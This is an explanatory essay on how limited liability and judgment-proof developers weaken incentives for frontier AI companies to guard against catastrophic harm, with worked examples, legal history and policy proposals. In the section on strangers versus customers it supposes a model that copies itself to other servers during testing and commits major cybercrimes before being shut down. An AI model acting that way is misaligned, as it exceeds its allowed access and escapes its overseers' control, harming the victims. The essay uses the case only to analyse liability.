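# Limited liability and asymmetric payoffs in frontier AI development

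## How a company limits what its owners can lose

Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can lose the money they put into it but do not have to pay its debts. Almost all large businesses operate under this rule, including frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rule makes little practical difference as long as a company can pay for the damage it does. If the damage exceeds what the company can pay, the shareholders lose only the value of their shares, and the people harmed bear the rest of the loss. Economists call this an asymmetric payoff, because the shareholders' possible losses are capped but their possible gains are not. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on American law, Ramakrishnan argues that compensating everyone harmed in some conceivable misuses of frontier models would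 bankrupt even the richest developers.

### A company worth $100bn that does $1,000bn of harm

Suppose a company has assets of $100bn and no debts. Its owners hold shares, and each share gives its holder a fraction of the profits the company pays out as dividends, usually a vote in choosing the directors, and a fraction of whatever would be left if the company closed and paid everyone it owed. Now suppose one of its AI systems causes $1,000bn of harm to people who never dealt with the company, and a court holds the company liable in tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages without having a contract with whoever caused the injury.

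The company now owes $1,000bn and can pay $100bn. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. The victims recover 10% of what they are owed. The other $900bn falls on the victims, on their life and property insurers, and on taxpayers if a government decides to help. A shareholder who owned 5% of the company loses a $5bn holding and owes nothing more. If the law instead divided the shortfall among the owners in proportion to their shares, that shareholder would owe another $45bn.

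People with claims against a company mostly can't recover the profits it has already paid to its owners, either. Verstein (2024), in *Incorporating Responsibility*, gives the example of a sole shareholder who puts $1m into a company and draws $300,000 a year in dividends for twenty years, a total of $6m. A victim then brings a valid claim for $500,000. If the company has less than that, the victim is not paid in full, and the shareholder keeps all $6m.

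Frontier developers have several types of owner. Founders often hold large stakes for which they paid very little. Employees receive shares or options as part of their pay. Venture funds invest money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families. Technology companies hold minority stakes or own a developer outright, and public shareholders own part of a developer through the stock market, often by holding shares in one of those technology companies. None of these owners can lose more than their stake, but the amount they invested varies widely. If a developer collapsed, a fund that had paid $200m for shares now worth $2bn would lose $2bn of wealth, though it spent only $200m. Limited liability also applies at each layer of ownership. If a listed technology company owns the developer, victims would have to overcome the limited liability of both companies to reach the listed company's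 shareholders.

### Where the rule came from

General limited liability dates from the nineteenth century. In 1811 New York passed a law that let people set up manufacturing companies with up to $100,000 of capital without a special act of the legislature, and this law is often considered the first modern limited liability statute. In England people could form a joint-stock company by registration from 1844, but its members remained liable for its debts until the Limited Liability Act of 1855, which covered companies with more than 25 members. Parliament replaced that act a year later and lowered the minimum to seven. Opponents feared that limited liability would make business less honest. The Conservative writer Edward William Cox complained in 1855 that it let a man speculate for profit without answering for the losses. Supporters wanted many people to invest their savings in large enterprises,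 which few would do if buying a share put everything they owned at risk. France and most American states had similar laws by 1860, and most of Europe followed within a few decades. But California kept shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and Verstein notes that American Express acquired limited liability only in 1965.

### The corporate veil

Limited liability rests on the idea that a company is a legal person separate from its owners, with its own property and debts. Lawyers usually call this separation the corporate veil. Courts occasionally "pierce the veil", which means they set the separation aside and make shareholders pay the company's debts.

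In a standard teaching case, a New York taxi injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The main owner of the business, William Carlton, had divided twenty cabs among ten companies. Each company carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab and had paid out its income to investors as it came in. Walkovszky sued Carlton himself, but in 1966 New York's highest court held that the companies' having so few assets was not enough by itself to pierce the veil.

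According to Verstein, a plaintiff trying to pierce the corporate veil generally has to show two things. The first is that the owner dominated the company or that the company had no real separate existence. The second is that injustice would follow if the court still treated the owner and the company as separate. A company that keeps proper accounts, records its meetings and makes clear in what capacity its people are acting will usually defeat the claim on the first requirement. These steps are not hard, and Verstein concludes that piercing rarely succeeds against a sophisticated defendant. A frontier developer with a legal department and outside investors is a highly sophisticated defendant.

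The same protection covers a parent company. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the cost of cleaning up pollution, the Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts under the federal clean-up statute unless a court can pierce the corporate veil. The Court also held, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, that a parent is directly liable if it operates the polluting facility itself rather than just running the subsidiary. By analogy, a technology company that owns an AI developer would be safer from liability if it only held shares than if it took part in the work that went wrong, although *Bestfoods* interpreted only one environmental statute.

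The corporate veil protects people only as shareholders, so a founder who personally commits a tort is still liable for it. Shareholders can also remain liable after a company dissolves. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman's much-cited 1991 attack on limited liability, explains that state law commonly leaves them exposed for three to five years, broadly up to the amount they received when the company distributed its assets. If harm surfaces after that, the victims may have nobody to sue.

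### Who gets paid first

Most companies have debts, which make the victims' position worse. When a company cannot pay everyone, a bankruptcy court divides its assets in a set order. Secured lenders, who can take particular assets such as a data centre if their loan goes unpaid, come first. Under the American rule, as Hansmann and Kraakman describe it, accident victims rank behind them and share what is left with the general creditors, such as suppliers and unsecured bondholders, in proportion to what each is owed. Shareholders collect only if everyone else has been paid in full.

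Suppose the $100bn company had borrowed $40bn against its data centres and owed another $10bn to suppliers and bondholders. After the catastrophe, the secured lenders take their $40bn first. That leaves $60bn to meet claims of $1,010bn, or about 5.9 cents on the dollar. The victims receive about $59bn, compared with $100bn from a company of the same size without debts. The owners also had less to lose, because only $50bn of the company was theirs. For this reason, Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability, combined with this order of payment, gives the owners of risky companies a reason to borrow more. They add that this advantage of borrowing would disappear if victims ranked ahead of lenders, since lenders would charge for the risk of losing their money to accident victims.

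Lenders can protect themselves because they deal with the company beforehand. A bank that worries about a borrower can charge more interest, ask for security, insist on a personal guarantee from the founder, or refuse the loan. A business customer can negotiate the price, ask for a warranty, or demand proof of insurance. An individual who clicks through standard terms has much less room to bargain but can still decline the product. Lawyers call all of these people voluntary creditors. Someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack is an involuntary creditor, who never agreed to the risk, received nothing for bearing it, and may never have heard of the developer. Hansmann and Kraakman draw a similar distinction in their proposal, which would make shareholders pay for torts in proportion to their holdings but keep limited liability for contractual debts.

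### Four limits that people confuse

"Capped liability" in AI can refer to a limit on what shareholders can lose, a limit on what the company can lose, a limit set by law or a limit in an insurance policy. These limits work differently, and removing one leaves the others in place.

Limited liability protects shareholders. If a legislature abolished it, the victims in the example could pursue the owners for the missing $900bn.

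The company itself can lose only what it has. No statute reduces the $1,000bn it owes, but it can pay only the first $100bn. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes from this that the prospect of damages cannot give a company enough financial reason to guard against harms larger than its own worth.

A liability cap is a limit, set by statute or contract, on what the company itself owes. If Congress had capped damages for AI accidents at $20bn, the company would pay that amount and stay in business, and its shares would still be worth roughly $80bn. A cap can therefore reduce what victims receive even when the company has plenty of money. Limited liability has no effect in that situation. Legislatures can also remove liability altogether for certain kinds of harm. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example,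 online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have themselves restricted liability for very large harms because they thought "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society. A cap in a contract is weaker because it generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

The insurer sets the last limit. A liability policy pays up to a stated sum (the policy limit) and lists the kinds of loss it will not cover (the exclusions). These terms determine how much the insurer adds to the money available to victims, but they do not reduce what the company owes. In the example, a $500m policy would raise the amount victims share from $100bn to $100.5bn, unless it excluded the event. The example uses $500m because an underwriting director at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that, outside specialty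 markets, no corporation could buy more than $400m to $500m of liability cover. He or she also said that most of the 500 largest American companies bought less than $200m. Those numbers are more than three decades old and may be a poor guide to today's market. As of 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found it unclear from the public record whether frontier developers had such insurance at all.

### When a developer is liable in the first place

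A company owes damages only if a court finds it liable, and that depends on the standard the court applies. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference between negligence and strict liability. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a gap in the company's containment and damages millions of machines worldwide. Under negligence, the machines' owners would have to prove that the company failed to take precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, and that this failure caused their losses. A court would consider expert opinion, other developers' practices and whether the company broke any safety statute. Under strict liability, the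 machines' owners would still have to trace the damage to the company, but the quality of its containment would not matter. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add to it. Products liability, the law on defective goods, mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, and the mixture varies by state.

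Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only standard that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It is unclear whether a model counts as a "product", because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The first sizeable group of lawsuits is now in the courts, and many allege that a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide or, in a few cases, to a killing. In one of the earliest, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the claim, and by January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle it together with four related cases. Settlements leave the legal questions unanswered, but legislatures have begun to answer a few of them. A 2025 California law, for example, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

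Courts have not settled whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model. American states disagree about the closest parallel, the liability of gun manufacturers for mass shootings. Negligence law also protects people against bodily injury and property damage but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under current doctrine, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Similarly, if much of the $1,000bn in a catastrophe were lost income unconnected to any injury or property damage, the company might never owe that part, whatever assets it had.

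## The case that capped losses lead to too much risk

Someone who cannot pay for the harm they might do has too little reason to avoid doing it. This argument usually starts from the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he considers a person with $30,000 who may face a judgment for $100,000. That person loses $30,000 whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 has no effect on the person's behavior. The same is true of companies. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100m. Because its own loss stops at $100m, the utility may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety. Several writers now make the same argument about frontier AI developers.

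### How much a company spends on care

Shavell set the argument out as a small mathematical model. Let x be what the company spends on care, which includes anything it gives up to make harm less likely, such as the earnings it loses by delaying a release. Let p(x) be the probability of a catastrophe at that level of care, and H the harm a catastrophe would do. Society bears the cost of the care and also the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. The best level of care is therefore the one that minimises

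x + p(x)H

Now suppose the law makes the company pay for any catastrophe it causes, but the company has assets of only A. It will pay H or A, whichever is smaller, so it minimises

x + p(x)min(H, A)

If A is larger than H, these two sums are the same and the company chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If A is smaller, the company leaves part of the harm out of its calculation.

Suppose, for example, that H is $1,000bn and p(x) = 0.02e^(-x/5), with x in billions of dollars. With no spending on care, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and the expected harm is $20bn. Each extra $5bn of care removes almost two thirds of the remaining risk. The first dollar avoids $4 of expected harm, and later dollars avoid less. Spending more stops being worthwhile when another dollar avoids only $1 of expected harm, which happens at about $6.9bn. At that point the risk is 0.5%, the expected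 harm is $5bn, and the total cost to society, including the care, is about $11.9bn.

If a company has $100bn, the first dollar it spends on the same precautions still avoids $4 of expected harm but saves the company only 40 cents in expected damages. The company therefore spends nothing, and the risk stays at 2%. A company with $500bn saves $2 in expected damages with its first dollar, and it keeps spending up to about $3.5bn, which lowers the risk to 1%.

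In this example, a company with less than $250bn spends nothing on care. Doubling its assets from $100bn to $200bn would change nothing, so a reform that put somewhat more of the owners' money at stake might have no effect on safety. The $250bn threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and it would be lower if the first precautions were cheaper or more effective. But Shavell proves more generally that an injurer takes no care if his assets are below some level, and that above it his care rises with his assets.

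A is everything the decision-makers could lose. Under limited liability, that is the company's own assets. If shareholders had to pay the company's debts, A would also include their personal wealth, and the company would have more reason to be careful. Their wealth is finite too, so abolishing limited liability would narrow the gap between A and H but might not close it.

The gap affects only precautions against very large harms. Suppose a company with $100bn can buy two precautions for $0.5bn each. The first lowers the chance of a $10bn accident by ten percentage points, and the second lowers the chance of a $1,000bn catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each avoids $1bn of expected harm, so society should want both. The first saves the company $1bn in expected damages, but the second saves it only $0.1bn because it can lose at most $100bn, so it will buy only the first. A developer could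 therefore have a good record on everyday harms and still neglect the worst ones, although some safety measures work against both.

### Why a negligence rule can help

The company in the example so far faces strict liability. Suppose it faces a negligence rule instead, and the courts set the required standard of care at the level best for society, $6.9bn. The company can then meet the standard and owe nothing, or fall short and risk losing everything it has.

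Meeting the negligence standard is worth the money for a company with $500bn. Under strict liability, this company spends $3.5bn on care, faces a 1% chance of catastrophe and expects to pay $5bn in damages. Raising its spending to $6.9bn would cost about $3.5bn more but only halve the expected damages, saving $2.5bn, so the company does not do it. Under negligence, the same increase would remove the whole $5bn, because a company that meets the standard is not liable. Shavell calls this the sharper incentive of the negligence rule.

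| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of catastrophe | Care under negligence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | none | 2% | none | 2% |
| $300bn | $0.9bn | 1.7% | $0.9bn | 1.7% |
| $500bn | $3.5bn | 1% | $6.9bn | 0.5% |
| $1,000bn | $6.9bn | 0.5% | $6.9bn | 0.5% |

A company meets the standard of care only if it has more than about $368bn in assets. Below that, it is cheaper to be careless and risk losing the assets. For instance, a company with $100bn that takes no care expects to pay $2bn, while meeting the standard would cost it $6.9bn. A negligence rule therefore helps with companies that are rich enough for liability to deter them but too poor to pay for the whole catastrophe.

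This advantage depends on courts being able to tell careful companies from careless ones. Suppose victims could prove a company's carelessness only half the time. A careless company with $500bn would then behave like one with $250bn, and it would go back to spending nothing. Carelessness may well be hard to prove in AI cases, and courts will also have trouble finding the right standard for a new technology. If they rely on what other developers do, and none of those developers can pay for a catastrophe either, the standard may be far too low.

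### Whether to go ahead at all

A company also has to decide whether to build or release something at all. Under strict liability, the company with $100bn spends nothing on care and expects to pay $2bn in damages, so it will go ahead if the project earns it more than $2bn. But the project's expected harm is $20bn, and even with the best possible care, its total cost to society would be $11.9bn.

This problem remains under a negligence rule. A company that meets the standard of care spends $6.9bn on care and owes nothing for the $5bn of expected harm that remains. It will therefore go ahead with any project that earns more than $6.9bn, although society gains only if the project is worth more than $11.9bn. Shavell points out that this happens even when a company can pay damages in full.

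Strict liability leads a company to choose the right projects and spend the right amount on care only if it can pay for the harm it causes. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that developers of the most powerful AI should face strict liability for catastrophes. He writes that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. In the example, replacing negligence with strict liability would make a company with $500bn more selective, raising the amount it would need to expect from a project from $6.9bn to $8.5bn. But the company would also halve its spending on care, and the chance of catastrophe in the projects it did pursue would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

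Insurance could in principle correct both decisions, because an insured company pays for the expected harm in advance through its premiums. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself against the full $100,000, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Similarly, the company with $100bn expects to lose $2bn if it is uninsured. If an insurer covered the whole catastrophe at a fair price and could check the company's precautions, the company would pay a $5bn premium on top of $6.9bn for care. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof injurer who looks only at average outcomes never buys cover voluntarily, and that one who dislikes risk buys it only if he has enough to lose. This is the main reason economists give for making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory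 liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the drawbacks of that remedy.

### Shares as options on the company

The same incentive appears in financial economics, where the usual worry is unpaid lenders rather than injured strangers. In 1974 Robert Merton built a theory of corporate debt on the similarity between shares and call options. A call option is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Its holder uses it if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price and otherwise walks away. Shareholders can also walk away. If the company's assets are worth V and it owes L, its shares are worth

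max(V - L, 0)

This is whatever the debts leave over, or nothing, and L includes any damages owed to accident victims.

Shares, like options, can become more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose a company owes $80bn. It can choose a safe project that leaves it with assets of $100bn, or a gamble that leaves it with either $150bn or $50bn, each equally likely, which also averages $100bn. The shareholders get $20bn from the safe project. They get either $70bn or nothing from the gamble, an average of $35bn. The extra $15bn comes from the creditors, who receive $80bn if the company chooses the safe project but an average of $65bn if it gambles. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier project because others bear part of its losses.

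In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that lenders expect owners to take too much risk and pay less for the company's bonds, so the owners bear the cost when they borrow. Accident victims become creditors without choosing to, so they can't demand compensation for the risk in advance.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 95% chance of earning $50bn and a 5% chance of causing $2,000bn of harm. The owners can lose at most $100bn. Their expected gain is 95% of $50bn minus 5% of $100bn, or $42.5bn. Society's expected result is 95% of $50bn minus 5% of $2,000bn, a loss of $52.5bn. The owners would turn the release down only if they had more than $950bn to lose.

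These owners would expect to gain from the release as long as the chance of catastrophe was below one in three, but society should decline it if the chance is above about 2.4%.

This calculation counts the developer's earnings as the whole benefit of the release. Users may gain more than they pay, and the technology may help people who never buy it. If a successful release produced about $55bn of these extra benefits, society would break even at a 5% risk. People who want to limit developers' liability base much of their case on such benefits. But the owners can ignore both the extra benefits and the extra harm, so their willingness to release the model is no evidence that it is worth releasing.

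### The argument applied to AI developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this argument to AI most directly. He writes that frontier developers underinvest in safety partly because their ability to pay effectively caps their liability. For scale, he cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. He suggests that an AI system might help someone release an even worse virus. He proposes making the other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot.

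*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a similar example from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball imagines someone using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. On these figures, the company could lose at most its full value, equal to 16% of the damage. Ball describes such risks as massive negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than the decision-makers.

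A disaster that killed most people or destroyed the legal system might leave nobody to sue and no one to bring the claim. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. In the formula, H could grow without limit while A stayed the same, so a developer would have no more financial reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent an accident that bankrupted it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil had raised the same problem earlier in 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that developers would still take too many risks even if they paid in full for every harm a court could remedy, and he proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases.

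The argument is stronger when an accident hurts strangers than when it hurts a company's customers, a distinction Trout (2025) draws in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Customers who know a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it, and a bad reputation reduces the company's sales, so the market gives the company some reason to be careful even without liability. Strangers don't have this influence. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought the model yet, so customers cannot punish the developer for carelessness.

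None of this measures how much developers spend on safety or how much they should. Friedman infers from their incentives that they underinvest, but he does not estimate by how much.

### What competition adds

The examples so far have involved one company acting alone, but competition can lead companies to take even more risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Careful development takes longer and costs more. This is a serious disadvantage if the first company to release a new kind of system wins customers who are slow to leave, or gets priority access to scarce chips and researchers. Each company may then cut its precautions to save time, even if all of them would prefer to be more careful.

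In the release example, suppose the developer could wait six months and use the time to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. With no competitors, and ignoring the smaller costs of delay, the owners would expect to gain $48.5bn by waiting and $42.5bn by releasing the model at once. They would wait, because a catastrophe would also cost them their earnings. Now suppose a rival would use the six months to take $10bn of those earnings. Waiting would then be worth only $38.6bn to the owners, so they would release the model immediately. They would do the same if they expected to lose more than about $6bn to the rival.

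Owners who had to pay for all $2,000bn of harm would wait instead. Releasing at once would lose them $52.5bn on average, while waiting would earn them about $20bn, even after the rival had taken its share. In this example, the race gives owners a reason to hurry only because other people bear most of the resulting loss.

Friedman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. He quotes Elon Musk, the founder of the developer xAI, as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots, then realised that the work would happen with or without him and decided to take part. A developer who reasons this way may be right about the facts, because if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay protects people only from that company's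 model.

This argument has limits too. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry. They also say that their analysis describes a pessimistic case. Trout finds that the economic literature on competition and product safety is mixed. When safety research has a large upfront cost, more competition leaves each company with fewer sales to recover that cost, so companies do less research. But when products are close substitutes, companies may compete on safety and even spend too much on it.

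### Economic models of AI regulation

At least two groups of economists have built models that apply capped losses directly to AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, models a single developer with a new algorithm and two periods in which to sell it. The algorithm may harm people who do not use it. In the first period the developer can sell it to everyone or test it on a limited group, and the test may reveal how harmful it is. In the second period the developer decides whether to sell it widely or withdraw it.

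A developer that pays no damages considers only the harm it suffers itself. If it suffers none, it skips the test and sells to everyone at once, as long as customers will pay for the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues add a charge equal to all the harm the algorithm does to households, which works like strict liability. When the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the charge leads the developer to make the choices that are best for society.

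They next assume that the charge in each period cannot exceed the developer's sales revenue in that period. The charge then fails in both periods, because the developer ignores any harm above the limit. An advance tax based on the harm the regulator expects works in the second period but not in the first. Compulsory testing, followed by a regulator's decision about wider release, still produces the best result.

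Guerreiro and colleagues call their restriction limited liability, but it limits what the company itself pays, so it describes a judgment-proof developer. Capping payments at one period's sales revenue is also severe, because a developer with a high stock market value and modest sales could pay much more by selling assets or issuing shares. The policy conclusion has also changed between versions of the paper. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that approval or compulsory testing was not enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result even with capped payments. In the 2026 version, testing and approval achieve the best result without any liability.

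In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products that partly run themselves, such as self-driving cars. In their model, AI can cause ordinary accidents and may also cause harm so extreme that holding the company fully liable is impractical. Making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can help, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy. It can also lead them to do the right amount of research that makes the AI safer in general. But liability cannot produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at the extreme risk, and Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting that risk can do better. Their result fits the earlier example, in which a company paid to prevent a $10bn accident and ignored a $1,000bn one.

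### Where the model may go wrong

Shavell's formula treats the probability of an accident as known, but nobody knows it for advanced AI. Friedman reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts it between 10% and 25%. Guerreiro and colleagues note that two other leading researchers, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, have dismissed such fears as overblown.

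Optimism has the same effect on the calculation as having few assets. Suppose a company could pay the full $1,000bn but thought the risk was a tenth of its true size. If it took no care, it would expect to pay $2bn, the same as the company with $100bn that estimated the risk correctly, so it would also spend nothing on care. Guerreiro and colleagues find in their main model that damages paid after the event do not correct a developer who underestimates the risk, even if it can pay them in full. So if developers are reckless mainly because they are optimistic, making their owners pay more will help less than Shavell's argument implies.

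Another problem is that Shavell treats care as a burden on the injurer that uses up none of its money. AI safety work does use up money, on researchers and computing power, and whatever a company spends on it is no longer available to pay victims. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that this makes care cheaper for a judgment-proof company. If a catastrophe would take everything the company has, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. In theory, such a company could even take too much care.

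Beard's point matters less when an accident is less likely. A dollar spent on care effectively costs the company about 50 cents if the chance of an accident is 50%, but 98 cents if the chance is 2%. In the earlier example, allowing for this would add about $15m to the $3.5bn that the company with $500bn spends on care. When the remaining risk is 0.5%, a company would take too much care only if it could pay more than 99.5% of the harm. Shavell gave essentially this reply to Beard, and Trout agrees that the effect does little to offset the problem for rare catastrophes. Trout adds that it applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe.

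Economists also disagree about whether negligence does better than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article with nearly the same title as Shavell's, finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money, which reverses the ranking. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the standard comparison of the two rules when injurers are insolvent. Counting care as money does not reverse the ranking in the example here, where the company with $500bn still spends about twice as much on care under negligence as under strict liability. But that result assumes that courts apply a precise standard without mistakes, so it only weakly supports negligence in AI cases.

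Finally, the model assumes that companies care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption to study the worst case, but they do not believe it, since the people who run and work for AI companies also care what their products do to others. They warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. Real developers take some precautions that the simplest version of the model would not predict. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before making it more widely available. A company might do this for ethical reasons, to protect its reputation, or because it fears smaller harms that it would have to pay for. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much care a particular developer will take. There is better support for its central prediction, that companies take less care when they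 cannot pay for the harm. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence for it.

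## The case for keeping shareholders' liability limited

The usual defence of limited liability is that large companies with thousands of owners could hardly raise money without it. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) make the best-known version of this argument in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. They accept that limited liability leads some companies to take too much risk at the expense of strangers. But they argue that making shareholders pay a company's debts would also stop useful projects from going ahead, and that this loss might be far larger.

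### What investors gain

Suppose a developer needs $40bn for chips, data centres and researchers. Few people have both that much money and the ability to build advanced AI. A company lets investors put up the money and bear the risk, while managers they may never meet decide how to spend it.

Easterbrook and Fischel's arguments are strongest against joint and several liability, the kind of rule that applies to business partners, which lets a victim demand the whole unpaid sum from any one owner. Under limited liability, a pension fund with assets of $100bn that invests $100m in the developer can lose only a thousandth of its assets, so it can reasonably leave the managers alone. If it could lose everything, it would want to know how the company tested each model before release, and so would every other investor. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that beyond some point this supervision costs more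 than it is worth, because investors who own a little of many companies lack the expertise to supervise any of them.

The fund would also have to monitor the other shareholders' finances, because it might have to cover their part of a $900bn shortfall if they could not pay. That risk would rise whenever a rich shareholder sold to a poorer one. It would also rise if a developer gave shares to its staff, since this would add hundreds of co-owners with little money.

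Without limited liability, shares would no longer have a single price. A billionaire has more to lose than a student and so would pay less for the same share. With limited liability, everyone can trade at one price regardless of wealth, and because that price reflects what traders know about the company, most investors can rely on it without doing their own research. Limited liability also makes takeovers easier, because a technology company that rescued a struggling developer would not have to cover the developer's debts with its own assets. Easterbrook and Fischel think the threat of a takeover makes managers work harder, but this depends on shares carrying votes, so it matters less at a developer whose founders keep control whatever the other investors want.

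Limited liability also lets investors spread their risks. Someone who divides $1m equally among 100 companies loses $10,000 when one of them fails. If she were liable for their debts, as a partner is, a single failure could cost her everything she owned, and each new holding would add to the risk. Investors would therefore own shares in fewer companies and expect a higher return. If they wanted 15% a year from the developer instead of 10%, its $40bn would cost another $2bn a year.

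Managers might also become too cautious. Suppose the $40bn pays for a model that has a 30% chance of earning $200bn and otherwise earns nothing. It would earn $60bn on average, so investors who can absorb the loss should want the company to build it. If failure could also leave them owing the company's debts, they might press managers to choose something safer. *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* gives some support for this. When American investment banks changed from partnerships to limited liability, they began raising money for riskier, more growth-focused companies.

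Easterbrook and Fischel treat every project that a company turns down as a loss to society if it would have made money on average. That is true only if the calculation of the average return includes the harm to everyone else. Investors who refused to fund the dangerous release in the earlier example would leave society better off, unless the release also brought large benefits that the developer could not charge for.

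### Strangers, founders and parent companies

Easterbrook and Fischel note that owners of small companies often give lenders a personal guarantee, while shareholders of large companies almost never do. They infer that limited liability suits both the shareholders and the lenders of large companies, since the two could easily agree on a guarantee. But this is little evidence that it suits involuntary creditors such as accident victims.

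Easterbrook and Fischel rely mainly on insurance to protect victims. Managers would suffer if their company went bankrupt, and they cannot spread that risk across many companies as shareholders can. Companies therefore have a reason to insure for more than they are worth, and insurers charge careless companies more. This works reasonably well for a company with a fleet of trucks, but Easterbrook and Fischel admit that it may fail when the possible losses are extremely large. Insurers exclude such losses, and may refuse to cover risks that would hit many customers at once. A company might then find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy and keep few assets in the business. The argument is therefore weakest for catastrophic harm, the kind at issue in frontier AI.

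Easterbrook and Fischel's case for limited liability is weaker for companies with only a few owners. If the owners run the business themselves, limited liability does not save them the trouble of supervising managers. They have little need for a market in their shares, and they can keep the profits of a gamble while leaving others with the losses. According to Easterbrook and Fischel, almost every case in which courts have pierced the corporate veil involved a company of this type. A private AI developer with a controlling founder and many outside investors lies somewhere between such a company and a large listed one.

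The arguments about small investors also do not apply when one company owns another. If victims could reach the assets of a listed technology company that owned a developer, the technology company's shareholders could still lose no more than their shares. Easterbrook and Fischel nevertheless oppose a rule that would always make parent companies liable. In their example, a large taxi firm that was liable for all its cabs would have higher costs than a firm with a single cab, even though the smaller firm would probably carry less insurance. In AI, the same rule could favour independent developers with less money over developers that belong to rich technology companies.

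### Making each shareholder pay a share

Hansmann and Kraakman, law professors at Yale and Harvard, proposed a rule designed to avoid most of these problems. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes the same fraction of the unpaid damages as they own of the company. If a developer worth $100bn leaves $900bn of damages unpaid, as in the first example, a holder of 1% loses shares worth $1bn and owes another $9bn. An employee with shares worth $100,000 owes $900,000, which is the same nine dollars for each dollar of shares.

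Hansmann and Kraakman use the example of a hotel company to compare pro rata liability with joint and several liability. A wealthy investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with no money own the rest. A fire causes $200m more damage than the company can pay. Under joint and several liability, the investor could owe all $200m. Under the pro rata rule, the investor owes 5% of that, or $10m, and the victims lose whatever the hoteliers cannot pay.

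Because no shareholder has to cover for another, nobody needs to check how rich the others are. Each share also carries the same expected cost. If the chance of the $1,000bn catastrophe is 2%, the developer's shareholders together expect to owe $18bn, or $18 for every $100 of shares. A billionaire and a pension fund would each pay $18 less for those shares, so the shares could still trade at a single price. Someone who could not pay the bill would deduct less, because bankruptcy would limit that person's loss. Hansmann and Kraakman thought this would matter little, since even a very large judgment would bankrupt few shareholders of a public company.

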